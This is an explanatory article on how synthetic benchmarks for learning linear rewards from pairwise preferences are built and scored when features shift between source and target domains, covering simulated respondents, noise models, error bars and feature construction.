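# Synthetic benchmarks for learning rewards from preferences when features change between training and use

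## Learning a reward from comparisons and using it elsewhere

A reward function assigns a number to each behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviours that a person likes better. Robots and other automated systems use such functions as their goal. A planning program searches for the behaviour with the highest number and carries it out. Few people can write down their own preferences as a function, so preference-based reward learning estimates the function from a person's choices between pairs of behaviours. Researchers often test these methods on synthetic benchmarks, in which a program with a known reward replaces the person. In the harder benchmarks, the learned reward must then be used in a second setting, where the available behaviours differ from those compared during learning.

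Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave two reasons for asking people to compare behaviours. People often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, for instance with a robot arm that has many joints, and they struggle to say how much numerical reward a behaviour deserves. Picking the better of two is easier, but each answer provides at most one bit of information, so a learner needs either many answers or well-chosen questions. A manufacturer also cannot choose one reward that suits everybody. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. How far it should stay from obstacles and how fast it should move depend on who owns the kitchen.

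### Trajectories, features and weights

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, study a robot that delivers food through a network of streets, and it makes a convenient example. A *trajectory* is one complete behaviour, here a whole route to the customer. The *features* of a trajectory, written φ, are the list of numbers that describes it: for the robot, the length of the route and the distance it covers on paved ground, grass, asphalt and concrete. A *linear reward* is the weighted sum of these numbers,

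R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

with one weight for each feature. A negative weight marks something to avoid. For a study with human participants, Tung and colleagues chose the weights −1.0 for length, −0.1 for paved ground, −2.0 for grass, −5.0 for asphalt and −0.1 for concrete. (They also rescaled the whole list to length one, which leaves the order of the routes unchanged.)

Suppose route A covers 300 metres of paved ground, while route B covers 100 metres of paved ground and 100 metres of grass. With distances in units of 100 metres, the reward for A is 3 × (−1.0) + 3 × (−0.1) = −3.3, and the reward for B is 2 × (−1.0) + 1 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−2.0) = −4.1. A person with these weights would prefer the robot to take route A, even though it is longer.

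The weights that generate the person's answers are the *true weights*, w*. The learner sees only which route the person picked, and uses this to estimate w*. The estimate is called the *learned weights*, ŵ. Because the reward is linear, learning it means finding a short list of numbers.

### From answers to beliefs about the weights

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, and they slip most often when the two options are close. The standard model of this has one formula:

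P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A, and β (beta) is the *choice sharpness*, which sets how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. At β = 0, the person picks at random. As β grows, errors become rare unless the rewards are nearly equal. The rewards of routes A and B differ by 0.8, so a person with β = 1 picks the detour 69% of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 92% of the time.

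Statisticians call this the logistic or Bradley–Terry model. Roboticists tend to describe the person as "Boltzmann rational" and write the probability as exp(βR(A)) divided by the sum of exp(βR(A)) and exp(βR(B)), which is equivalent for two options. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. In either notation, the probability depends only on β times the difference in reward. Doubling all the weights therefore has exactly the same effect on the answers as doubling β, and no number of answers can distinguish the two. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by restricting the size of the weights. Bıyık and colleagues draw true weights of length one, and Tung and colleagues cap the length at one.

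The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights from the answers. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, often one that favours none of them. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the learner's distribution over weights given the answers so far. Ellis and colleagues assume that the answers are independent of one another given the weights, so the learner can repeat the multiplication for each new answer.

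Suppose the learner knows everything about the customer except the weight on grass, which is equally likely to be −2 or 0. It asks about routes A and B, and the customer picks route A, the detour. With β = 1, the chance of that answer is 69% if the weight is −2. If the weight is 0, route B is better by 1.2, and the chance is only 23%. The answer raises the probability of −2 from 50% to about 75%. A second such answer, about another pair with the same differences, would raise it to about 90%. If both routes had stayed on paved ground, the customer's answer would have been equally likely under either weight, and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

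### Source and target

That last possibility causes problems when a learned reward is used in a new domain. The *source* is the domain in which the person compares trajectories, and the *target* is the domain in which the learned reward is used. Suppose the source is a district without grass and the target is a park. In the source the grass entry is zero for every route, so the person's answers provide no information about the grass weight. A learner that began by treating positive and negative weights alike therefore estimates it as zero. If every other weight is right, the learner's predictions in the source are faultless. In the park, however, it values route A at −3.3 and route B at −2.1, so it sends the robot across the lawn and the customer loses 0.8 in true reward.

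More generally, the learner's error about the gap in reward between two trajectories is

(ŵ − w*)·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

An error in one weight does harm in proportion to how much that feature differs between the available trajectories, so the same error can be harmless in one domain and harmful in another. If the learned weights were exactly right, the expression would be zero for any pair, and a linear reward would transfer to any target domain. Feature change does harm in this setting because the person answers a limited number of questions, and those questions determine some weights more precisely than others.

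Sadigh and colleagues noted in 2017 that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that standard reward learning still assumes that training and test trajectories come from the same distribution. Their examples come from demonstrations, but the difficulty is the same. If a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant that liquids should stay away from anything water can damage. The demonstrations fit both readings, and only a new scene with a different object on the table can separate them.

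Ellis and colleagues mention safety and ease as reasons to collect comparisons in one setting and use them in another. A team may prefer to learn the reward in simulation before a real robot moves, and most people find it easier to compare the writing in two paragraphs than in two scientific articles. In language models, a difference between the two settings can also arise during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with reward models that learn from the outputs of an early version of a language model and then score the outputs of later versions, which differ more and more from the early one.

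### Three things that can change

In all of these cases, the person wants the same thing before and after the move. *Feature shift* means that the distribution of features changes between source and target while the true weights stay the same. It is easy to confuse with two other changes.

The person's preferences may change. If the customer who disliked grass stops minding it, w* itself changes. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) presents a system that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers, and gives each shopper's weights a time index to allow for such drift. It measures drift as the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one round to the next, so a total of zero means stable preferences. Preference drift can make old answers out of date, whereas under feature shift they remain true but may concern the wrong features.

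A person may also want the same thing but answer differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this change deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements.) In one example, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 at the goal. Given two short stretches of driving, a person who adds up the points prefers one, while a person who looks at how far each stretch departs from the best possible decisions prefers the other, though both have the same reward in mind. In one experiment the researchers displayed one of these quantities next to the paths, and in another they trained people to calculate it. Both times, the answers moved close to the intended preference model. Rewording the question had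 a weaker effect, significant only in some settings. A learner that applies the choice formula without accounting for such influences will attribute the difference in answers to the weights.

Keeping the three apart matters because a method that copes with one may fail on another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this case for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They split the interaction between a system and its surroundings into five components, including the reward, and found that methods ranked differently depending on which component changed. They conclude that anyone who claims a method is robust should name the changes it was tested under.

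Real data seldom let an experimenter change the features while holding everything else fixed, as a simulation does. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models for language on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind. A model that did well on HelpSteer3, a collection of judgements about helpfulness, was substantially less accurate on a helpfulness collection from Anthropic. But such collections can differ in their prompts, the style of the responses, the instructions to annotators and the annotators' own standards, all at once, so any mixture of these could have caused the drop in accuracy.

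### Why researchers simulate the person

The stronger reason for simulating is that computing the error in ŵ requires the true weights w*, which we can't observe for a real person.

Studies with people have found partial ways round this. Bıyık and colleagues showed each participant two trajectories, each the best according to a different learning method, and asked which fitted the participant's preferences better. The answers can rank the two methods, but they don't measure how far either learned reward is from the true one. Tung and colleagues instead told their 25 participants which preferences to follow. In the delivery task the robot was to avoid asphalt roads, and participants also heard that routes over grass might use more energy. The researchers could then score the learned reward against the weights they had specified. However, the score also reflects how well participants follow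 the preferences they are given, and Tung and colleagues suspect that a few outlying results came from participants who did not follow the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their participants a reward function through a small driving game, so that they too could compare the learned reward with a known one.

A program with assigned weights can take the place of a person with assigned preferences. This *simulated respondent* computes both rewards from w* and answers with the random errors of the choice formula. Unlike people, it doesn't get tired; Tung and colleagues limited their study to three methods to spare the participants. Ellis and colleagues drew 50 sets of true weights at random, and say the benefit is being able to score against the true reward. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) uses 200 random reward functions, 100 for tuning the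 method and 100 for testing it. It tests every method on the same functions, so a statistical test can compare the methods pair by pair. The paper also recommends tuning a system on simulated rewards before deploying it with real users.

The design comes from robotics, where Sadigh and colleagues tried their method in a simulated driving task before trying it with real people. By 2021 the field had a software library, which *APReL* (2021) presents along with a short history of the field. Ellis and colleagues describe random true weights and a linear reward as common practice in that literature, and they used the design to test transfer to a separate target domain. The design is still used. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) generates answers from a known reward through the Bradley–Terry model and fits linear weights to them, and *Online LLM Personalization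 from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) has a simulator with linear rewards and logistic answers for matching language-model personas to users.

With a separate target, the benchmark has five steps:

1. Draw the true weights w* at random.
2. Generate features for two sets of trajectories, one for the source and one for the target. In the testbed of Ellis and colleagues each trajectory has 15 features, and ten of them follow a different distribution in the target.
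3. Simulate answers to comparisons between source trajectories, using w* and the choice formula.
4. Fit the learned weights to those answers, usually by way of the posterior.
5. Score the learned reward on the target trajectories against the reward that w* gives them.

Many of these learners choose their own questions, updating their posterior after each answer and using it to pick the next pair. Some true weights are easier to find than others, so instead of relying on one run, researchers repeat the whole loop with new true weights and average the scores.

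## Simulating the person: random true weights and noisy answers

To simulate a person, an experimenter needs a set of true weights and a rule that turns rewards into answers. Published benchmarks differ in both, which affects how hard the learning problem is for any method.

### Drawing the true weights

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 weight vectors uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length one. A program can do this by drawing each weight from a standard normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length. This makes every direction equally likely, whereas drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 before dividing would favour directions in which many weights have a similar size. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) also drew weight vectors of length one, and repeated their learning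 experiments 200 times.

Ellis and colleagues generated 50 weight vectors for their 15-feature testbed and say only that they did so randomly. If their procedure favoured no direction, then after rescaling to length one, a typical weight has a size of about 0.26 (one divided by the square root of 15), and the largest of the fifteen is usually around 0.5. Almost every simulated person would therefore care at least a little about nearly every feature, and very few would care about only two or three.

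Ten of the fifteen features change their distribution in the target. With weights drawn this way, those ten carry on average two-thirds of the squared weight, and in roughly two draws out of three their share lies between a half and five-sixths. The shift therefore affects most simulated people to a similar degree. If most weights were set to zero instead, the shift would barely affect some people and would change everything that others cared about.

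In *CRED*, Tung and colleagues sampled 1,000 random weight vectors, sorted them into ten clusters with K-means, and used the centre of each cluster as one simulated user. The clustering was meant to spread the users out, since ten vectors drawn directly might happen to lie close together. How well ten users cover the possibilities depends on the number of features. The lunar-lander task has two features, and ten evenly spaced directions around a circle are only 36 degrees apart. The tabletop task has eight features, one for each of seven kinds of object and one for the length of the trajectory. Eight weights can have 256 combinations of signs, so ten users leave out most of them.

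Clustering also makes the simulated user's answers noisier unless the experimenter rescales the cluster centres. A centre is the average of vectors that point in somewhat different directions, so it is shorter than they typically are, and the choice formula in *CRED* has no separate β to make up for the lost length.

### Drivers who dislike the road

Uniform draws make positive and negative weights equally likely. In Wilde and colleagues' driving task, one feature measures how well the car's heading matches the road. A negative weight on that feature describes a user who wants the car not to follow the road, which they call irrational. Such behaviour isn't rare, because three of the task's four features have an obviously sensible direction (follow the road, stay in the lane, keep away from the other car) and a random draw gets all three signs right only one time in eight.

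Real drivers' preferences are much more alike than uniformly drawn weights. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) asked ten people to compare trajectories in a driving simulator, with instructions to aim for safe and efficient driving. The learned preferences were very close to each other, though two people differed somewhat on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses. In a second task, a robot tossed an object towards two baskets and participants could choose either as the target. Their preferences fell into four groups, so a uniform draw is more unrealistic for some tasks than for others.

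There is still a good case for drawing the true weights at random, because the experimenter doesn't have to guess what people want and can't bias the benchmark towards a favoured reward. But the average score then includes many simulated people whose preferences no real person has. It also doesn't reflect the advantage of starting from sensible assumptions, such as that drivers want to stay on the road, although a learner that does so should need to ask real drivers fewer questions.

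The objection does not apply to the synthetic testbed of Ellis and colleagues, because its features are random numbers without meaning, and reversing a feature's sign gives an equally plausible feature. It applies, however, to their experiment with Reddit comments, where 50 random vectors represent different views on writing quality. The features in that experiment include scores for hatefulness, offensiveness and relevance to the original post, along with several readability formulas that measure much the same thing. If the signs are random, half of the simulated readers reward hateful comments, and many reward difficult prose on one readability formula while penalising it on another.

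### Length and sharpness

Answers cannot separate β from the overall size of the weights. To see what they can reveal, write the true weights as a length s times a direction u, where u has length one. The choice formula then depends on

β · w\*·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = (βs) · u·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

The answers give information about the direction u and the product βs. If the length s is fixed at 1, β alone describes how reliable the respondent is.

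Some researchers require the learned weights to have a length of at most one, rather than exactly one. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, justify this cap by noting that multiplying all weights by a positive number leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Such scaling preserves which trajectory has the higher reward, but it changes the probability of a mistake. In a model without a separate β, weights of length 0.5 describe a respondent with half the sharpness of one whose weights have length one, so a learner under a cap can fit inconsistent answers by shortening its weights. With many features, however, a learner that starts with a uniform distribution over all vectors no longer than one initially gives short weights little probability. The median length is 0.84 for four features and 0.95 for fifteen.

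A learner can also estimate β from the answers. *APReL* lets researchers choose which parameters of the assumed human model to fix and which to learn, and its user guide treats β, which it calls the "rationality coefficient", as a setting separate from the weights. A learner that estimates both β and the weights should hold the length of the weight vector at exactly one, because increasing that length otherwise has the same effect on the answers as increasing β.

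### How often the respondent is wrong

A value of β means little until we know how far apart the rewards are. Suppose the true weights have length one and the features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as in the source domain of Ellis and colleagues. For two random trajectories, each feature difference has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The difference in reward is the weighted sum of these, with variance

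2(w₁² + w₂² + …) = 2,

because the squared weights add up to one. The number of features drops out, so the result is the same for 4 features as for 15.

If the two rewards differ by d, the respondent picks the worse trajectory with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β|d|)). Averaging this over d, which is normally distributed with variance 2, gives the overall share of wrong answers. That share is 27.5% at β = 1 (by numerical integration), 17% at β = 2, and about 9% at β = 4. For larger β it is close to 0.39/β, so doubling β roughly halves the errors.

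Bıyık and colleagues used the choice formula without a β in 2019, which amounts to β = 1, and scaled their features to unit variance. Their features were not independent normal numbers, so 27.5% is only a rough guide to how often their simulated person would err on random pairs. Ellis and colleagues went the other way and chose the error rate first. They tuned β until about 95% of simulated answers agreed with the true reward. Under the assumptions above, that requires β ≈ 7.7. (At 7.74, the integral gives 5.0% wrong answers.)

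The value 7.7 is for the product βs. If Ellis and colleagues drew each of the 15 weights from a standard normal distribution and did not rescale them, the typical weight vector had length about 3.8, and a β of about 2 would give the same agreement. The simulated people would then differ in reliability, with error rates mostly between 4% and 6%. Tuning β to a target agreement rate makes these details matter less and gives "95%" the same meaning in experiments whose features have quite different scales.

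At this sharpness, most mistakes occur on pairs with similar rewards. About 17% of random pairs have rewards that differ by less than 0.3, and these pairs account for 87% of the wrong answers. For a pair with the median difference, 0.95, the chance of a mistake is below one in a thousand.

### Error rates on chosen pairs

When a learner chooses its questions instead of asking about random pairs, the simulated user's error rate depends on how it chooses them. Wilde and colleagues recorded the probability that their simulated user would answer correctly under two query rules, one based on information about the weights and the other on the loss from acting on the wrong weights. In the driving task, the mean probability was 0.84 for the first rule and 0.94 for the second. The same kind of simulated user was used for both rules, with weights of length one and no separate β.

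The figures also depend on the task. When Wilde and colleagues added features such as acceleration and distance travelled to the driving task, the two figures rose to 0.92 and 0.96, which they attribute to larger differences in cost between the paths. In a third task, where a robot crosses areas that the user has marked as desirable or undesirable, both were 0.99. The same choice formula thus gave wrong answers between 1% and 16% of the time. It is unsafe to compare two papers' results just because both "use β = 1", unless their features have similar scales.

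The rate also changes during a run. In the driving task, both rules started with questions that the user almost always answered correctly, and later questions were harder. This is expected, because as a learner gets closer to the true weights, the trajectories it still can't rank tend to have similar rewards. Calibrating the user to 95% on random pairs therefore doesn't guarantee 95% on the questions a learner asks, and two learners in the same benchmark can receive answers of different quality. A rule that asks easier questions has a real advantage if the choice formula describes people well, but the benchmark exaggerates that advantage if people's errors depend less on the difference in reward than the formula assumes.

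In some experiments, the simulated person never makes mistakes. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh simulated noisy answers only in an artificial linear system. In their driving, landing, swimming and tossing tasks, the respondent always picked the better trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues used error-free respondents again in their 2024 paper to keep noise from affecting the comparison between methods, although the learning methods still allowed for wrong answers. Error-free answers isolate the effect of how questions are chosen, but they also hide any difference in how well methods recover from a wrong answer.

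### "About equal"

A person who sees two nearly identical trajectories may prefer not to choose. Bıyık and colleagues added a third answer, "About Equal", with a threshold δ (delta) that represents the smallest difference the person can perceive. The probability of picking A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

with the same formula for B after swapping the letters, and the third answer takes what is left:

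P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

When δ = 0, the respondent never answers "about equal" and the model reduces to the ordinary choice formula. Bıyık and colleagues set δ = 1 in their main simulations. For two identical trajectories, the respondent then says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If trajectory A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probabilities are 50% for A, 38% for "about equal" and 12% for B. With δ = 0, they would be 73% for A and 27% for B.

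So δ is a soft threshold. With δ = 1, the respondent picks one of two identical trajectories more often than not, and at a difference of 3 it still answers "about equal" 10% of the time. Averaged over random pairs with unit-length weights and standard normal features, 52% of its answers are right, 35% are "about equal" and 13% are wrong. The "about equal" option halves the errors but also removes more than a quarter of the right answers. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. For a respondent with β = 7.7, δ = 1 corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.13.

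In the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, learners improved when respondents could answer "about equal". The improvement could come from fewer wrong answers or from the information in the answer itself, since "about equal" indicates that the two rewards are close. To separate these explanations, they ran the experiment with the "about equal" answers and again with those answers discarded. Using them helped in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks and made very little difference in the linear system. In another simulation, they gave each of 100 users a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 and gave the learner only the constraint that it was not negative. Providing the true threshold improved learning, but the "about equal" option helped even when the learner had to estimate the threshold.

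*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences in simulated walking and manipulation tasks, uses a hard threshold instead. Its "Equal" respondent declares a tie whenever the two trajectories' rewards differ by less than a set amount. On a task with a four-legged walker, learners did better with this respondent than with one that always named the better trajectory.

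### Constant errors

Another respondent in *B-Pref* identifies the better trajectory, then gives the opposite answer with a fixed probability ε, which Lee and colleagues set at 0.1. This error might represent a slip of the finger, and it is as likely on an obvious question as on a close one. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, repeats the definitions of both this respondent and the one that declares ties.

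Simulated respondents with the same average error rate can make their mistakes on different pairs. If a respondent has a constant 5% chance of error, the 17% of random pairs with the closest rewards account for 17% of the mistakes. For a logistic respondent with the same overall accuracy, those pairs account for 87%. Most of the constant-error respondent's mistakes are therefore on pairs with a clear difference in reward. These mistakes are the harmful ones for a learner that assumes the logistic formula, because it assigns them almost no probability and shifts its estimate a long way to fit them.

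The constant-error model also changes what a learner can infer from an answer. In the earlier delivery-robot example, the weight on grass was either −2 or 0, and one answer in favour of the detour raised the probability of −2 from 50% to about 75%. A learner that assumes a constant 85% accuracy would raise it to 85%, and to 97% after a second such answer, regardless of how much the rewards differ. Because only the sign of the difference matters under this model, the learner can't infer the length of the weights from the answers. Wilde and colleagues' learner used this model with 85% accuracy, while their simulated user followed the logistic formula.

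The program behind *B-Pref* can combine both kinds of error. It draws an answer from the choice formula and then flips it with probability ε. If the formula alone gives a wrong answer with probability q, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)q. For any ε under one half, this never falls below ε, even when one trajectory is far better. In their tests, however, Lee and colleagues varied one thing at a time to isolate its effect. The two algorithms they tested did fairly well when all labels were correct, but often did poorly with either the constant-error respondent or a logistic one with β = 1.

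### What the error bars measure

Researchers usually plot the average score over all draws with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Ellis and colleagues plot both for 50 runs, and Bıyık and colleagues (2019) for 100.

The standard error measures how precisely the experiment estimates the *average* score, and is easily mistaken for the variation between people. With 50 runs, the standard deviation across simulated people is about seven times the standard error, so an average of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. Wilde and colleagues used box plots, which show the variation directly. In their robot task with marked areas, after eight questions chosen for information about the weights, the median user's robot took the best possible path, but the mean excess cost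 was still about 15% because a minority of users had much worse results. A mean with a small error bar would not have shown this difference between users.

Results also vary between runs because each run has new true weights, new random errors by the respondent and often new random samples inside the learner. To measure how much of this variation comes from the true weights, an experimenter would need to run each set of weights several times. In *B-Pref*, each task has one fixed true reward, so the 95% confidence intervals over ten runs reflect randomness in training and in the answers, not variation across rewards.

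When researchers test two methods on the same true weights, the individual error bars understate how precisely the experiment can compare them. Suppose each method has a standard error of 0.02. If the runs were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.028. If weights that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.013. Two curves with overlapping bars may therefore differ reliably, which a test on the paired differences can check.

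The points on a learning curve come from the same runs, so a method's leads after 10, 20 and 30 questions are not three independent results. Bıyık and Sadigh based their significance tests in 2018 on ten simulations at nine different numbers of questions, and the nine results from each simulation are closely related. The 2024 paper by Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh avoids this problem by reducing each run to one number, the area under its learning curve, and comparing the methods over 100 shared reward functions.

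More draws make the average more precise only for the chosen setup. Going from 50 draws to 5,000 would shrink the error bars tenfold, but every run would still use the same distribution of true weights, the same β and the same kind of mistake. The 95% confidence intervals in *CRED* are computed over ten users whom Tung and colleagues deliberately spread out, so the usual formula for a random sample does not strictly apply. To learn whether a ranking of methods holds for noisier people, or for people who care about only a few features, an experimenter has to change those settings and rerun the benchmark.

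## Constructing source and target features

Besides a simulated person, a benchmark needs a source set and a target set of trajectories. In a synthetic testbed these are lists of random numbers, so the experimenter decides exactly how the two sets differ. It is easy to build a shift whose effect on the learner's predictions is much larger or smaller than it appears.

### Fifteen features, ten of them two-valued

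Ellis and colleagues draw each of the 15 source features independently from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, five features keep this distribution. Each of the other ten follows an equal mixture of N(−1, 10⁻⁴) and N(1, 10⁻⁴). Both components have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a shifted feature is usually within 0.02 of −1 or 1. It therefore resembles the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a route crosses a bridge, more than a continuous quantity like distance or speed.

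This change is very large when measured by how often the same trajectories appear in both domains. At the centre of a spike, a feature value is about 82 times as probable in the target as in the source, and for all ten features together the ratio exceeds 10¹⁹. The chance that a source trajectory has all ten features within 0.02 of −1 or 1 is roughly one in 10¹⁷, so the learner will practically never be asked about a trajectory that could have come from the target.

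The shift hardly changes the features' means, variances or correlations. Ellis and colleagues do not list these values, but they follow from the definition. A shifted feature has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.0001 = 1.0001, and the ten features stay uncorrelated if they are drawn independently.

Since answers depend on differences between trajectories, the differences matter more than the features themselves. In the source, the difference between two trajectories on one feature follows N(0, 2). For a shifted feature in the target, the two trajectories have the same value half the time, and otherwise they are 2 apart. The difference is therefore about −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its variance is

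¼ · (−2)² + ½ · 0² + ¼ · 2² = 2,

the same as before.

The difference in reward is a weighted sum of the differences on all 15 features, and the summing removes most of the remaining departure from a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution, for which it is 0. It is −1 for the difference on a single shifted feature. For the difference in reward, with true weights of length one, it is minus the sum of w⁴ over the ten shifted features. If all 15 weights are equal, each w⁴ is 1/225 and the excess kurtosis is −10/225, or about −0.044. For weights drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, it averages −0.12. On a graph, the reward differences in the target would be hard to tell from those in the source.

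The shift therefore changes the shape of the feature distributions, which matters mainly for people who care about very few features. Suppose someone cares about a single shifted feature and answers with β = 7.7, the sharpness that gives 95% correct answers in the source. This person would pick the worse trajectory in about 24% of target pairs, because half of those pairs are practically tied for them. Random weights on 15 features almost never produce such a person.

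The learner's errors carry over just as smoothly. Write e = ŵ − w\* for the error in the weights, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, which has their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. For two trajectories drawn independently from the same domain, the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference is

2 eᵀΣe.

In the source, Σ is the identity matrix, so this is twice the squared length of e. In the target it is the same to within one part in ten thousand, whichever weights are wrong. Other scores may depend on the change of shape, but any difference between the query rules that Ellis and colleagues compare on this testbed cannot come from some features varying more in the target than in the source.

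### Offsets and stretches

A designer who wants a stronger shift might start with the means. Suppose every target trajectory has the same vector m added to its features. In a comparison it cancels:

(φ(A) + m) − (φ(B) + m) = φ(A) − φ(B).

If a new district is two kilometres further from the restaurant, every delivery route gets two kilometres longer. A learner still ranks the routes in the same order, even if its weight on length is badly wrong. Comparisons also cannot identify a constant offset in the reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that adding a constant to a score function leaves every predicted preference unchanged. For language models, the constant may differ between prompts, because people compare responses to the same prompt. A benchmark that shifts only the feature means and scores the reward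 on comparisons within the target therefore does not test robustness to the shift.

An offset that applies to only some of the trajectories does not cancel. This can happen when a researcher pairs responses from two language models whose average features differ by a vector α. The learner's error about the reward difference then has a mean of e·α. The offset also matters if it changes the effect of another feature. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Changing the task can therefore reverse a preference between a shorter and a longer response. A linear testbed with task and conciseness as its two features leaves out this reversal because no fixed weights can produce it.

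The designer can also change a feature's variance. Multiplying feature i by s in the target changes the variance of its difference from 2 to 2s², so an error eᵢ in its weight contributes 2s²eᵢ² to the mean squared error. With s = 3, the same error contributes nine times as much as it would without scaling.

But stretching a feature also enlarges the true differences in reward. Suppose the source determines all the weights equally well and the true weights have no favoured direction. Stretching ten of the 15 target features then multiplies the mean squared error and the average variance of the true reward differences by the same factor, so on average the learner is no worse at ranking. To make ranking harder, the designer has to make a feature vary less in the source than in the target, so that the learner estimates the weights that matter most least accurately.

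Researchers can also remove a shift by accident. In their Reddit experiment, Ellis and colleagues learn from comments in r/askvet and test on comments in r/askphilosophy, using a reward that is linear in the features "after normalization". If that meant rescaling each forum's features separately to mean 0 and variance 1, any difference in means or variances between the forums would vanish, as in the synthetic testbed. The weights would also change meaning. If readability scores had twice the standard deviation among philosophy comments, one raw point of readability would count half as much there, so the same w\* would describe a different preference. Rescaling both forums with the same constants avoids both problems.

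### Correlated features

Features can keep their means and variances while changing how they go together. Suppose a learner puts too much weight on one feature and too little on another, by the same amount e. If the features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the mean squared error in the reward difference is

4e²(1 − ρ).

When the features rise and fall together, the two mistakes nearly cancel and are hard to detect from the answers. With e = 0.1, the error is 0.004 at ρ = 0.9. The same learned weights give an error of 0.072, 18 times as large, in a target with ρ = −0.8.

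Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on real text with simulated preferences. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model responses scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. The simulated person's reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and the person always preferred the response with the higher reward. The researchers selected training sets of 15,000 pairs of responses so that the differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They tested each trained model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

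Such opposed pairs are also the informative ones in training. If one response wins on both scores, any positive weights predict the same answer, so an error-free respondent reveals nothing about their ratio. For normally distributed differences, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of opposed pairs as

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation in training | Share of opposed pairs, by the formula | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on opposed pairs |
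|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The model trained at a correlation of 0.9 lost nearly ten percentage points on the opposed pairs. The training data explains only part of this loss, since even the model trained without any correlation lost about five points, probably because the two scores partly cancel on these pairs and leave a smaller difference in reward. The last column shows the effect of the training correlation more clearly, because the kind of test pair stays the same while accuracy falls by 6.7 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test falls by less than two points, so that test gives little warning of the problem.

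This is a realistic amount of correlation, since the two scores have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback. However, the experiment isn't a pure test of the linear case, because the models' input was a language model's internal representation of the text rather than the scores. Some of the errors therefore come from the difficulty of recognising truthfulness. In a testbed with known features, the designer can study the effect of correlation alone.

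### Features that never vary in the source

At a correlation of exactly 1, opposed pairs disappear and the two weights can no longer be told apart. A single weight also cannot be learned if its feature is constant in the source, as in the earlier example of the district without grass.

A learner can still infer the size of that weight if it knows β, knows that the true weight vector has length one, and has a precise estimate of the other 14 weights, because the last weight must account for the remaining length. It cannot infer the sign, so it learns how strongly the customer feels about grass but not whether the customer likes it. The posterior has two equal peaks, one positive and one negative, and their average is zero.

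Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If the preferences in the data follow a Bradley–Terry model, fitting one with unlimited data recovers the correct choice probabilities for essentially every pair compared in the data, but the theorem does not cover other pairs. A linear reward extends the guarantee to many other pairs, because it correctly predicts any new pair whose feature difference is a linear combination of differences the person has already judged. With 15 features, 15 linearly independent differences are enough. The gap between source and target trajectories in the testbed of Ellis and colleagues therefore does little harm, because the source trajectories vary in all 15 directions even though they almost never resemble target trajectories.

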